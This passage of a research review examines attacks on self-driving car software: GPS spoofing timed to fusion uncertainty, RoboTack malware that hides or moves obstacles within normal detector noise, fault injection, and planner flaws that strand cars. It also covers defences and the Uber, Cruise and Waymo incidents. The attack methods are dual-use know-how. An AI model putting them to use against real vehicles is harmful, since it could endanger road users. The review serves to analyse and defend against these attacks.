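Most of this success came from timing. On the Sunnyvale recording, the full attack reached the off-road distance 98 per cent of the time. An attack that kept the small error constant throughout succeeded 14 per cent of the time, and one that increased the error from the start, without waiting for a drift, succeeded 10 per cent of the time. Random false positions succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time.

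The headline rates also depend on the attacker knowing the best settings in advance. For each recording, the team tried 180 combinations of starting error and growth rate and reported the best one, which was different for every recording. In a fairer test, they chose the settings on four KAIST recordings and applied them to the fifth. The average success rates fell to 84.2 per cent for leaving the road and 80.7 per cent for entering the oncoming lane. To choose settings this way, an attacker would still need to practise beforehand on cars of the same model.

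An attacker using FusionRipper does not need access to the victim's software or LiDAR data, but has to follow the car, track its position to within a few centimetres, and make the car's satellite receiver report false positions with a normal level of uncertainty. According to the project's web page, *FusionRipper*, this means owning a self-driving car with similar sensors. The page suggests a rival company as a likely attacker, since a car that strays out of its lane damages its maker's reputation even if nobody is hurt.

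### Doubts about a real attack

The evidence is weakest on the radio signal. Shen and colleagues changed the GPS data in their recordings and did not transmit anything, partly because the law restricts GPS spoofing. They also tested how precise the attack must be. Adding random errors of about 6 centimetres to the false positions made almost no difference, but tripling those errors reduced the success rate on the Sunnyvale recording to 84.3 per cent for leaving the road and 74.2 per cent for entering the oncoming lane.

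However, the team took the size of those errors mostly from equipment datasheets and Apollo's published accuracy. They allowed just 1 centimetre, the receiver's rated accuracy, for the difference between the position the attacker intends and the one the victim's receiver computes. That figure may not hold for signals sent from a moving car, with buildings causing reflections and the real satellites still transmitting. The earlier spoofing of drones, yachts and Teslas that the team cites shows that receivers accept false signals, but not that an attacker can control the error to within a few centimetres for two minutes on a public road.

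Another limitation of recorded data is that the car cannot respond to steering. To account for this, the team ran Apollo's control software and adjusted the recorded positions to match its commands. Success rates on the Sunnyvale recording fell only slightly, to 97.0 and 93.9 per cent. The team also ran the complete Apollo system in a driving simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one demonstration and a stop sign in another. But the car was moving at 1 metre a second, which is slower than walking pace.

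It is also unclear how many real cars are vulnerable. FusionRipper succeeded every time against two other fusion systems built for general robotics, but these were already off by more than a metre without an attack, and random false positions usually defeated them too. Apollo's was the only production-grade software the team could obtain, so they could not tell whether other companies' cars, such as Waymo's, were vulnerable. The attack doesn't apply to Tesla's Autopilot, which the project page describes as following lane markings by camera, with a driver ready to take over. A summary published by Synced (2021) reported that the team had contacted 29 companies, of which 17 had begun investigating and one was working on a fix. The summary also urged companies to keep safety drivers in their test cars.

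### Why speed and acceleration matter

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) that the car's own motion makes some vulnerable periods predictable. The 2020 study had treated these periods as mostly a matter of luck. If the filter's estimate of the car's orientation is slightly wrong, the filter adds the acceleration measured by the IMU in slightly the wrong direction, so hard acceleration makes its prediction less certain. In simulations without sensor noise, the filter gave GPS more weight as acceleration increased. The same false GPS reading caused a larger sideways error at higher speeds, and in fast, sharp turns the error was up to 31 per cent larger than expected.

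Their attack therefore begins when the car is accelerating or cruising at speed, without first testing for a drift. On Apollo driving data, with large errors added to make the spoofing less precise, it produced a deviation large enough to take the car off the road in 82 per cent of attempts and into the oncoming lane in 73.5 per cent. Under the same errors, the figures for FusionRipper were 59.5 and 45.5 per cent. The comparison favours the new attack because it started only during selected periods of acceleration or cruising, while FusionRipper started at random points.

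FusionRipper was also less successful in the re-test than in the original study, even compared with the original's test with tripled errors. The new error model includes the attacker's reaction time, which may explain part of the difference. Success depends heavily on how precisely an attacker can work in practice, which neither team measured with real radio signals.

The 2025 study added a physical test. The team ran Apollo on a small autonomous vehicle on a closed road and fed false GPS positions directly into its data. The vehicle hit the kerb both when driving straight and when turning. This is good evidence that a real controller will follow a corrupted position estimate, at least at the test speeds of 1 to 4 metres a second. The vehicle could not go much faster, so the effect remains untested at normal road speeds.

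### Detecting the false signal

One defence is to stop false GPS readings before they reach the filter. Receivers can check for unusual signal strength, and several antennas can check whether signals arrive from the directions of the satellites. Shen and colleagues warn that advanced spoofers can evade some of these checks, and that an attacker can record and replay cryptographically signed signals.

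Newer detectors analyse the pattern of positions over time. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) addresses attackers who split one large jump into many small ones, such as a 10-metre error built up in ten one-metre steps. It uses a clustering method whose limits adapt to the variation in clean data. However, an error of 90 centimetres in the fused position is enough to take a car off a local road, so a detector that works at the scale of one-metre steps may be too coarse to protect a car's place in its lane.

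*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the false track matches both the car's real movements and the road layout. The paper argues that such a track can evade the filter's numerical checks entirely. Antenna arrays could still expose it, but many cars lack them, so the paper proposes detecting the spoofing with a vision-language model, a neural network that handles both images and text.

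A better LiDAR locator would leave fewer vulnerable periods, but Shen and colleagues saw no quick way to remove them. The 2020 recordings came from high-end sensors and still contained enough of these periods for the attack to work. Attackers can also target the LiDAR locator directly. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) presents laser attacks that exploit weaknesses in matching scans to a map.

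### Checking the lane markings

The most thoroughly tested defence uses a camera to measure the car's position between the lane markings. If the fused estimate places the car in the centre of its lane while the camera shows it 50 centimetres to the left, one of them must be wrong. Driver-assistance systems already detect lane markings, but fully self-driving systems have generally not used them for localisation, because they show where a car is within its lane but not where it is on the map.

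Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) built this check, called LD3, in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*. On recorded data, it detected every FusionRipper attack before the car touched the lane line, with no false alarms. They also tested LD3 on a car-sized self-driving test vehicle, which detected the attack and stopped in its lane. When they ran the attack without LD3, the vehicle left the lane and the researchers had to stop it themselves.

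Comparable checks for drones predict the vehicle's position from its control commands and compare that with GPS. The version the team tested did little better than random guessing on car data. A car's motion is hard to predict accurately at speed or on a curve, and the margin for error is small. An error of half a metre can put a car across the lane line, though it might not matter to a drone in open air.

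Once LD3 detects an attack, the car must still estimate its position to steer while it slows down. The software combines the camera's measurement with the fused estimate and gives less weight to whichever is pushing the car sideways more aggressively. This also limits the harm if an attacker targets lane detection. In simulation, an attacker who knew how LD3 worked and tried to avoid detection could not push the car far enough to succeed. The researchers did not test simultaneous attacks on localisation and lane detection, which they considered too difficult at present.

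Lane markings are often missing at junctions, but the team argues that this leaves only a small gap. Only 15 of 1,813 attack starting points led to a successful attack on a stretch without markings, because an attacker cannot choose when the filter will become uncertain. The findings in *The Ghost Navigator* weaken that argument. At junctions, cars often accelerate from a standstill or out of a turn, two of the situations the newer attack targets. Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker could create such a situation by braking in front of the victim. The newer attack might therefore succeed at junctions more often than the 2023 figure suggests.

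In 2020, Shen and colleagues warned that a car that stops when it detects spoofing might stop in a highway lane, because even perfect detection would leave it without the reliable map position it needs to find the shoulder safely. Correcting the position and driving on would be better, but that means fusing the camera's measurements with the other sources, and a false reading could take over the new filter in the same way.

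A lane check also cannot detect an error in the car's estimated position along the road. A car that is 10 metres behind its estimated position can still be centred in its lane, but it may turn too early or stop in the wrong place. Shen and colleagues note that cameras are particularly poor at measuring position in this direction, because stop lines are the only road markings that help.

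## Malware that chooses when to hide or move an obstacle

A satellite spoofer outside a car has to wait for signs that the car's localisation is vulnerable. Malware inside the car can time its attack better if it can read the camera images. It can estimate how far away the nearest pedestrian is and how fast the car is approaching, then wait until a small error would be dangerous.

In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) designed malware called RoboTack and tested it in a driving simulator. When RoboTack chose the moment to hide or move an obstacle in the car's path, 52.6 per cent of runs ended in what the researchers counted as a crash, compared with 5.1 per cent when they started the same kinds of deception at random times.

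### The safety margin

RoboTack's timing depends on a measure that the same group had published a year earlier. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, defined it as:

safety margin = distance the car can travel before hitting something − distance it needs to stop

A car moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v² / 2a to stop. At 12 metres per second (43 km/h) with 6 m/s² of braking, that is 144 / 12, or 12 metres, so the car can stop for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead with 8 metres to spare. If the pedestrian disappears from the car's view of the scene for one second, the car travels another 12 metres at full speed. When the pedestrian reappears, the car has only 8 metres left and still needs 12 to stop, so even with full braking it hits the pedestrian at about 7 metres per second.

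Hiding the pedestrian for the same one second turns a safe stop into a collision only if the gap starts when the car is between 12 and 24 metres away. If it starts at 40 metres, the car still has 28 metres left afterwards, which is enough to stop. At 10 metres, the car could not have stopped anyway. The car crosses the 12-to-24-metre range in one second, so an attack at a random moment will usually fall outside that range.

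RoboTack predicts these moments with a small neural network. The network takes the current margin, the obstacle's relative speed and acceleration, and the number of camera frames to alter, and predicts the margin that would remain after the attack. The researchers trained it on simulated drives with attacks that started at different margins and lasted for different lengths of time. The malware looks for the shortest attack that would make the margin dangerously small, and does nothing if that attack would last suspiciously long.

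RoboTack uses simple rules to choose the type of deception. If the obstacle is in the car's lane, RoboTack hides it or makes it appear to move out of the way. If the obstacle is beside the lane, RoboTack makes it appear to move in, so the car brakes hard for no reason.

### How small displacements reach the planner

In each camera frame, the detector draws a box around every object it finds, and the boxes are always slightly misplaced. Jha and colleagues measured these errors over ten minutes of simulated driving with YOLOv3, the detector they examined in Baidu's Apollo. The errors roughly followed a normal distribution. The detector also sometimes lost an object for many frames in a row.

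RoboTack keeps its attacks within the range of the detector's normal errors. To move an obstacle, it makes pixel changes on the obstacle that are barely visible to a human eye and shift the detector's box by no more than one standard deviation of the usual error. When it hides an object, it does so for no longer than the 99th percentile of the detector's natural misses.

A single shift of that size would hardly matter, but RoboTack's errors all point the same way, like those of a slow satellite spoofer, so the Kalman filter tracking each object registers them as movement. Suppose a camera takes 15 frames a second and each false box is 10 centimetres (an invented distance) further left than the last. After ten frames, the car ahead appears to be a metre left of its true position and moving sideways at up to 1.5 metres per second. The prediction software extends that motion, and the planner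 maintains speed or accelerates because the lane seems to be clearing.

The malware also has to keep each false box close enough to the existing track for the tracker to treat it as the same object. In the simulations, moving an obstacle to its false position generally took 4 to 20 frames. RoboTack then maintained the deception, and the whole attack lasted 10 to 65 frames, or at most about four seconds.

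A monitor could look for errors that keep falling on the same side, but a short attack gives it little evidence. If the object detector's errors fell randomly to the left or right, ten in a row on the same side would occur about once a minute for each tracked object. The team argued from the measured errors that RoboTack would escape notice, but did not report running it against a working intrusion detector.

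### Results in the simulator

The researchers ran Apollo 5.0 in the LGSVL driving simulator, with two cameras and a LiDAR, on a virtual street in Sunnyvale with a speed limit of 50 km/h. The car usually cruised at 45 km/h. In one scene it followed a slower car, and in another a pedestrian crossed the road illegally. The other two attack scenes had a parked car or a pedestrian beside the lane, with no real obstacle in the car's path.

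For comparison, the team repeated each attack with a random starting time and a random length. The table shows the percentage of runs that led to emergency braking or a crash.

| Scene and deception | Braking, chosen time | Braking, random time | Crash, chosen time | Crash, random time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead disappears | 53.5 | 11.6 | 31.7 | 4.4 |
| Car ahead seems to leave the lane | 37.3 | 7.3 | 17.3 | 2.8 |
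| Crossing pedestrian disappears | 94.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 | 10.4 |
| Crossing pedestrian seems to leave the lane | 97.8 | 6.6 | 84.1 | 3.5 |
| Parked car seems to enter the lane | 94.6 | 50.0 | – | – |
| Roadside pedestrian seems to enter the lane | 78.5 | 48.1 | – | – |

Across all six, the car braked hard in 75.2 per cent of the runs with chosen timing and 27.0 per cent of those with random timing. The 33-fold increase in emergency braking reported in the paper's abstract is relative to a weaker baseline of 131 runs in mixed traffic, where the target and the type of deception were also random. Only three of those runs led to emergency braking, and none led to a crash.

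The simulator stopped whenever the car came within 4 metres of an obstacle, so the researchers counted a run as a crash if the safety margin fell below 4 metres. Some of those cars might have stopped in time. But Apollo attempted emergency braking in every run counted as a crash, which is consistent with the car recognising the danger too late.

Pedestrians were much easier to attack than cars. Across both deceptions, the crash rate was 83 per cent for the pedestrian and 22 per cent for the car ahead. The difference came from sensor fusion. Apollo's LiDAR software could recognise a car at a distance where it still missed a pedestrian, so detecting the pedestrian depended more on the camera. Hiding the pedestrian typically took 14 frames, slightly less than a second, while hiding the car took 48 frames, or more than three seconds.

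### Does the attacker have access?

All these rates assume that the attacker knows the driving software's source code and can alter its live camera images. Jha and colleagues wrote that they "intentionally and explicitly skirt the problem of defining the threat model". Apollo's code is public, but they suggest that an attacker might need a rogue employee's help with a company's private software.

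For the camera images, the researchers cite a 2018 demonstration in which the security company Argus intercepted and changed data from a standalone automotive camera. The data had no encryption or digital signature. The method needed hardware on the camera's connection, and nobody did this to a moving car. The researchers also suggest that someone could hide malware in a component before the car is assembled. They tested neither route and instead simulated the attack using fault injection.

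RoboTack's designers also assumed that the car encrypts its steering and braking commands. On a car without that protection, such as the Jeep Cherokee that researchers hacked in 2015, an intruder can send false commands directly and has less reason to alter images. RoboTack would mainly suit an attacker who can reach the camera but not the controls, or who wants the crash to look like a perception fault.

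The 52.6 per cent is therefore the crash rate in scenes that the researchers chose, with the malware already installed and working. It doesn't measure how often an attacker could achieve that. The timing network learned from simulated drives with one version of Apollo, and its success fell as its predictions became less accurate. A software update that changed how the car brakes could also make the predictions less accurate and the attack less successful.

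### Searching for the faults that matter

Accidental faults occur at random moments, and most do no harm. In a 2019 study, Jha and colleagues injected about 5,000 random faults over several weeks into Apollo 3.0 and NVIDIA's driving system, DriveAV. None caused a hazard, which they defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle or drifting 80 centimetres from the lane centre.

In one set of 2,400 tests, researchers flipped bits in the calculations of DriveAV's graphics processor. Only 1.9 per cent of these faults changed a driving command without crashing the software, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35 per cent made the software crash or freeze, which the researchers expected backup systems to handle. The software recalculates the scene many times a second, so a correct result usually replaces a false one before the car has moved far. Filters and the controller smooth out much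 of the remaining error.

With 41 types of fault and 2,400 camera frames, a single driving scenario has 98,400 combinations. Simulating them all at nine minutes each would have taken 615 days, so the researchers built a tool called DriveFI to find the combinations worth simulating.

DriveFI first records a normal drive. It then estimates how a fault would spread using a Bayesian network, a model of how each variable's probable value depends on others. The network links perception, planned commands and the car's motion from one moment to the next, and the team fitted it to drives with and without faults. For each recorded frame, DriveFI replaces one value with a false one, such as full throttle, and estimates the new safety margin. If a positive margin falls to zero or below, DriveFI marks the fault as critical and runs it in the full simulator.

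In three Apollo scenarios, DriveFI found 561 critical faults in under four hours. Simulating the faults took about another 54 hours, and 460 of them caused hazards, mostly accidents involving a pedestrian. These 460 faults came from 68 of the 7,200 frames, less than 1 per cent.

Many of the dangerous frames occurred when the software first registered a pedestrian or when the car began to brake. Others occurred on turns where the car had no vehicle ahead to follow, so it depended on the lane markings. One scenario had no dangerous frames because the other vehicles stayed in a different lane. Dangerous moments are rare because they require both an obstacle and a safety margin so small that one error can eliminate it. A program can find these moments by calculating the margin in advance.

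About 82 per cent of the faults the search selected proved hazardous, but the team never ran the full set, so nobody knows how many dangerous faults, if any, the model wrongly classified as safe.

The two studies also suggest that duration matters when an attack corrupts only the camera data. DriveFI injected each fault into a single frame, and it never selected a fault that corrupted only the camera's object label. Its more frequent targets were the label after sensor fusion and the throttle command. RoboTack caused crashes through the camera alone, but it had to keep up the deception for many frames.

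### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* describes her as crossing outside a crosswalk. There was no attacker. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not correctly predict her path.

This happened because, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path each time it changed the object's classification. The radar first classified the woman as a vehicle. The LiDAR then classified her as an unknown object, and a second later as a vehicle. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the label switched several times between vehicle and unknown object, and then it changed to bicycle.

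After each change, the software treated her as stationary. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as those normally do. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, although her actual positions showed her walking across the road. Zhang and colleagues later produced a similar failure on recorded data by briefly relabelling a car as a motorcycle.

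The safety margin can be used to estimate how much time was lost this way. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second), and Uber limited its automatic braking to 7 m/s², so it needed about 29 metres to stop. It first detected the pedestrian from roughly 110 metres away. By this estimate, the margin reached zero about 1.5 seconds before impact. It would have reached zero earlier if the calculation included Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up.

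The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, because engineers worried about false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system would only warn the operator and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

Uber relied on the human operator for emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked on the remaining one. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off during self-driving tests. The NTSB blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for conditions that contributed to the crash.

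Uber later changed the software to keep using an object's tracking history and to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, by the estimate above, the car would have had ample room to stop.

### Which perception errors end in collisions

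In both Tempe and RoboTack, the planner received wrong information about where an obstacle was going, though the mechanisms differed. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) tested such errors without modelling their causes. They changed the list of objects as it passed from perception to control, then measured how often the car collided.

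The researchers simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, through a gap between five vehicles with right of way. They ran the simulation 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with the injection software switched on. Roughly 1 per cent of the runs without injected errors had a collision. Missed vehicles multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, a blind region in the car's view by 4.9, misjudging the direction of other vehicles by 2.5, phantom vehicles by 2.2 and delayed data by 1.8. Errors in the vehicles' distance from the junction had no statistically significant effect on collisions.

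Small changes in an error greatly changed its effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, while one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating the perceived scene 25 degrees to the right increased the odds sevenfold, but rotating it left did not increase them significantly, probably because of the direction of the traffic. Errors with a 1 or 5 per cent chance of occurring had no significant effect, which fits the 2019 finding that cars usually recover from isolated faults.

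The study also reports that the errors reduced the closest distance between vehicles by 1.6 metres on average. That result is harder to believe. In half of the test conditions, a single random draw decided whether an error would last for the whole run, with an average chance of about 18 per cent across the settings. The closest distance without injected errors averaged 8.62 metres. Even if it had been zero in every affected run, the average should have fallen by only about 1.57 metres, but it fell by 1.73. Switching on the injection software may have changed the runs in some other way.

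The collision figures do not have this problem, but they come from one simulated junction, with a simple controller and perception based on the simulator's true positions. Missed vehicles may matter most here because the car was looking for a gap in traffic. On a motorway, a phantom that causes hard braking might be more dangerous.

### Checks across sensors

A vehicle can catch these errors by comparing two independent accounts of the same space. DriveAV has a separate neural network that detects drivable road without needing to classify the objects on it. If the object detector misses a pedestrian, this network may still mark the road ahead as blocked. Jha and colleagues credited the network with part of DriveAV's resistance to missing obstacles, although they tested DriveAV and Apollo in different scenes. The network would be a weaker check against malware if it used the same altered camera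 images as the object detector.

Comparing the camera's track with the LiDAR's would catch some attacks that alter only the camera's track. If the camera shows a car leaving the lane while the LiDAR shows it staying in it, the software can delay accelerating until the two agree. This works less well for distant pedestrians, because the software may not have recognised them in the LiDAR data yet. Digital signatures on camera images could reveal changes made while the images travel to the computer, but not changes that malware makes after the computer has checked the signature.

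In the 2020 study, Jha and colleagues proposed making the detector and tracker less sensitive to noise by adjusting them while the vehicle is driving. A less sensitive tracker would follow a false sideways drift more slowly, but it could also be slower to detect a real swerve.

Nascimento and colleagues argue that a monitor should look for errors that threaten the car's current plan, and find them early enough for the car to recover. The monitor can use the safety margin to do this. It can delay responding to a disagreement about an object 100 metres away, but the same disagreement at 20 metres may justify slowing down immediately.

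Slowing down helps even before the software has identified which sensor is right. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 8 metres per second instead of 12 needs only 5.3 metres to stop, and it covers 8 metres in a second when the pedestrian is hidden. If the pedestrian is 20 metres away, the car can lose sight of them for a second and still stop with more than 6 metres to spare. The drawback is that the car will also slow down for harmless disagreements between sensors, and Uber held back its braking in Tempe to avoid reacting to false alarms.

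## Roadside objects that make a self-driving car stop

Slowing down when in doubt usually makes a self-driving car safer, but an attacker can exploit that caution without malware or false signals. A cardboard box beside the road can make the car stop if its planning software treats the box as blocking the lane. This can happen even when the sensors detect the box and locate it correctly.

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlanFuzz, a tool that searches for such flaws. The tool found nine in two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. Seven could leave a car stopped until it got outside help.

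### How an empty lane becomes a blocked one

One of the flaws is in the code that Apollo 5.0 uses to check whether a lane is wide enough to drive through. The code starts with the lane's two edges. If a stationary object is close to an edge, the code moves that edge inwards to keep a 0.4-metre buffer between the car and the object. It then compares the remaining width with the car's width.

Suppose a city lane is 2.7 metres wide, which is narrow but normal, and there is a box just outside the line on each side. The 0.4-metre buffer for each box can reduce the usable width to 1.9 metres. Apollo's default width for the car is 2.11 metres, so the planner marks the lane as blocked. If the road has only one lane, the car stops.

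The lane is empty, and the car could pass with about 30 centimetres to spare on each side. Wan and colleagues call this kind of failure a semantic denial of service. The software keeps running and the car hits nothing, but it abandons a manoeuvre it could have completed safely.

### Defining an unnecessary stop

A program can easily detect that a simulated car has stopped, but it also needs a rule for when stopping is wrong. Without one, it would report a flaw every time a car stopped for a box in the middle of its lane.

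PlanFuzz uses rules called planning invariants. Each one names a driving situation, sets conditions that make the surrounding objects harmless, and states what the planner should then do. For a single-lane road, the rule is roughly:

if every object nearby is harmless, the planner must not stop

The team wrote eight rules for what counts as harmless, based on common driving norms and covering lane following, lane changes, passing a blocked lane, junctions and parking. Under these rules, a stationary object is harmless if it is completely outside the lane, a vehicle if it is following the car or driving in the opposite lane, and a pedestrian if they are off the road and not heading towards the lane.

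The rules about which objects are harmless involve some judgement. Few people would object to a car driving past a box outside the lane, but a person standing beside a crossing may be about to step out, so a car is right to wait a few seconds, though not forever. The team checked every flaw by hand and reported no false positives, but that result depends on accepting their rules.

### How the search works

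PlanFuzz adds objects to a scene from a normal simulated drive. It then changes the objects' positions and sizes, swaps objects between scenes, and keeps the most promising arrangements for the next round. If a change puts a box inside the lane, the tool moves it back out before running the planner, so that any stop still breaks the rule.

The planner's output is little help in finding arrangements of objects that make the car stop. If one arrangement leaves 2.6 metres of usable width and another leaves 2.3, the car keeps driving in both cases, but the second is much closer to causing a stop. PlanFuzz can detect this because it tracks the point in the code where the usable width is compared with the car's width, and the gap between them has fallen from 49 centimetres to 19.

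The tool does this for each decision in the code that can lead to a stop, and combines them into one score:

distance from a stop = sum of (steps from the decision to the stop command × how close the decision is to changing)

In this formula, a smaller second number means the decision is closer to changing. The formula gives less weight to decisions that affect the stop only indirectly. The search favours arrangements with lower scores.

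To test PlanFuzz's design, the team reran it on scenes where it had already found the flaws. It took 46 seconds on average to find each one. It took 208 seconds without the score that guides it, and 165 seconds without the step that keeps objects harmless. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the flaws in 24 hours. Both features sped up the search, but the test didn't measure how long PlanFuzz would take on unfamiliar scenes.

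PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, so it mainly suits developers. Somebody exploiting a known flaw would need only ordinary objects or a car.

### What the tool found

Seven of the flaws were in Apollo and two were in Autoware. The team tested Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and found the same flaws in 6.0, the latest version at the time. Only one of the nine looked like a programming mistake. The other eight came from safety buffers that were too wide or from overcautious assumptions about what other road users would do.

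The researchers tested three of the flaws in a simulator with the complete driving software. A car running Autoware stopped about 10 metres before two boxes beside an empty road and was still there half an hour later. The researchers confirmed from the code that it would never have moved.

Apollo got stuck at a junction where every driver has to stop and the first to arrive goes first. It kept a list of vehicles and bicycles that had arrived earlier, and wrongly added parked bicycles beside the road. The parked bicycles never left, so the car waited indefinitely. In the third test, Apollo treated a car behind it as if that car were in the neighbouring lane, so it gave up a necessary lane change and missed its turn.

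The team also manually drove a real car along a marked lane in a car park, between a cardboard box and a rubbish bin, and ran Autoware on the recorded LiDAR data. The software detected both objects correctly but returned a stop decision in every frame. This shows that the flaw also appears with real sensor data, but the test did not include automatic braking or traffic.

The team could only test open-source planners, so it is unclear how many commercial cars have similar flaws. They cite a video of a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck near traffic cones for more than ten minutes, even though its display showed the surroundings correctly. Remote staff tried to help twice and made the problem worse. The team suspected the planner, but there was no official explanation.

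### False or late data in the planner

A planner can also fail when it has the right positions for the obstacles but the wrong position for its own car. *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on OpenPlanner 2.5, which a European self-driving shuttle programme uses on real roads.

OpenPlanner draws several parallel paths and calculates a cost for each:

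cost = weighted sum of distance from the central path, switching between paths, collision risk ahead, collision risk at the side, and visibility

It then follows the path with the lowest penalty. Most of these penalties depend on the car's position, so a false position can give a bad path a low penalty. The researchers assumed an attacker was already inside the car's network. They shifted or delayed the position data while the car overtook a slower vehicle. They ran the simulation 300 times without an attack and 100 times for each type of error. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome.

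| Error in the position data | Completed | Collided | Braked in the passing lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 4.6 | 19 |
| Sideways, 20–25 cm | 24 | 24 | 34 |
| Sideways, medium | 2 | 5 | 81 |
| Sideways, 1 m | 0 | 13 | 74 |
| Along the road, 20–25 cm | 24 | 23 | 30 |
| Along the road, medium | 5 | 58 | 25 |
| Along the road, 1 m | 0 | 34 | 51 |
| Delayed 0.3 s | 51 | 20 | 16 |
| Delayed 0.6 s | 47 | 21 | 17 |
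| Delayed 1.0 s | 29 | 41 | 14 |

The larger sideways errors caused fewer collisions than the smallest one, mostly because the car braked and got stuck in the passing lane. In this scenario, that lane was for oncoming traffic, but there was no traffic in the simulation apart from the two vehicles. On a real road, many of those stops could have ended in a head-on collision.

Collisions rose from 4.6 per cent to 20 per cent with a delay of only 0.3 seconds. Roberts and colleagues conclude that delays of up to about 0.6 seconds have little effect, but this is true only of the share of runs the car completed. The baseline is also weak. Even without an attack, the planner completed only about half of its runs, and the published outcomes for those runs add up to only about 90 per cent. The simulation was simple and left out the sensors, so the figures are better evidence that the planner is sensitive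 to these errors than of how often a real shuttle would crash.

The proposed defence is a second planner that runs alongside the main one. If the two disagree, the car can stop or switch to the second planner. This would work only if the second planner had its own source of position data, since two planners with the same false position could easily make the same mistake.

### Why less caution is not a simple repair

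Reducing Apollo's safety buffer from 0.4 to 0.2 metres would let the car pass the two boxes in the earlier example. But the buffer protects against errors in steering, localisation and the measured size of an object. With 30 centimetres to spare on each side, a car that drifts that far will hit a box. Wan and colleagues warn that developers may already have tuned these settings for safety, so reducing them could cause collisions.

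They suggest varying the buffer with speed. At 2 metres per second, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs only about 33 centimetres to stop, so it could use a smaller buffer while creeping between the boxes and still stop if something moved. An attacker could then slow the car down but not trap it. They left the details for future work because the right buffer also depends on the vehicle and the road.

Predictions about people are harder to adjust. One of the flaws made Apollo brake hard for a pedestrian who was already leaving the junction. A planner that ignored everyone walking out of the car's path would avoid that stop, but people can turn back, or another vehicle can hit them.

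### The Cruise crash: moving after a stop

A robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was involved in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from reports commissioned by Cruise. A woman crossed in front of the robotaxi against the pedestrian signal. The robotaxi predicted that she would be out of its way in time, and accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane.

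The woman left the lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in the next lane. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her at about 30 km/h. The robotaxi had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users.

Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman disagrees, because Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

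The robotaxi stopped with the woman underneath it, then started moving again about a twentieth of a second later to pull over. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Its software did not recognise that a person was trapped, and the car stopped only because the software detected a slipping wheel. If it had not detected the slip, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres, according to the reports.

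Exponent found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, to which it responded by pulling over. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, said the recall covered 950 vehicles, which could pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still.

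The dragging happened when the robotaxi moved again after stopping, so staying stopped would have prevented it. The car was trying to reach a stable stop, usually called a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that such a stop can still be dangerous, depending on where the car stops and what it does to get there. He argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

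### San Francisco: waiting for permission

Self-driving cars can also block the road while they wait for a person's permission to go. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road.

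A small overload is enough to create long waits. Suppose ten people each handle a request in 30 seconds, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 25 arrive every minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait more than seven minutes. (These numbers are invented. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, as SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported.)

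The best figures come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the state regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars in the affected area stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. The car eventually drove on in 96 per cent of these cases, and SFCTA counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops rather than cars.

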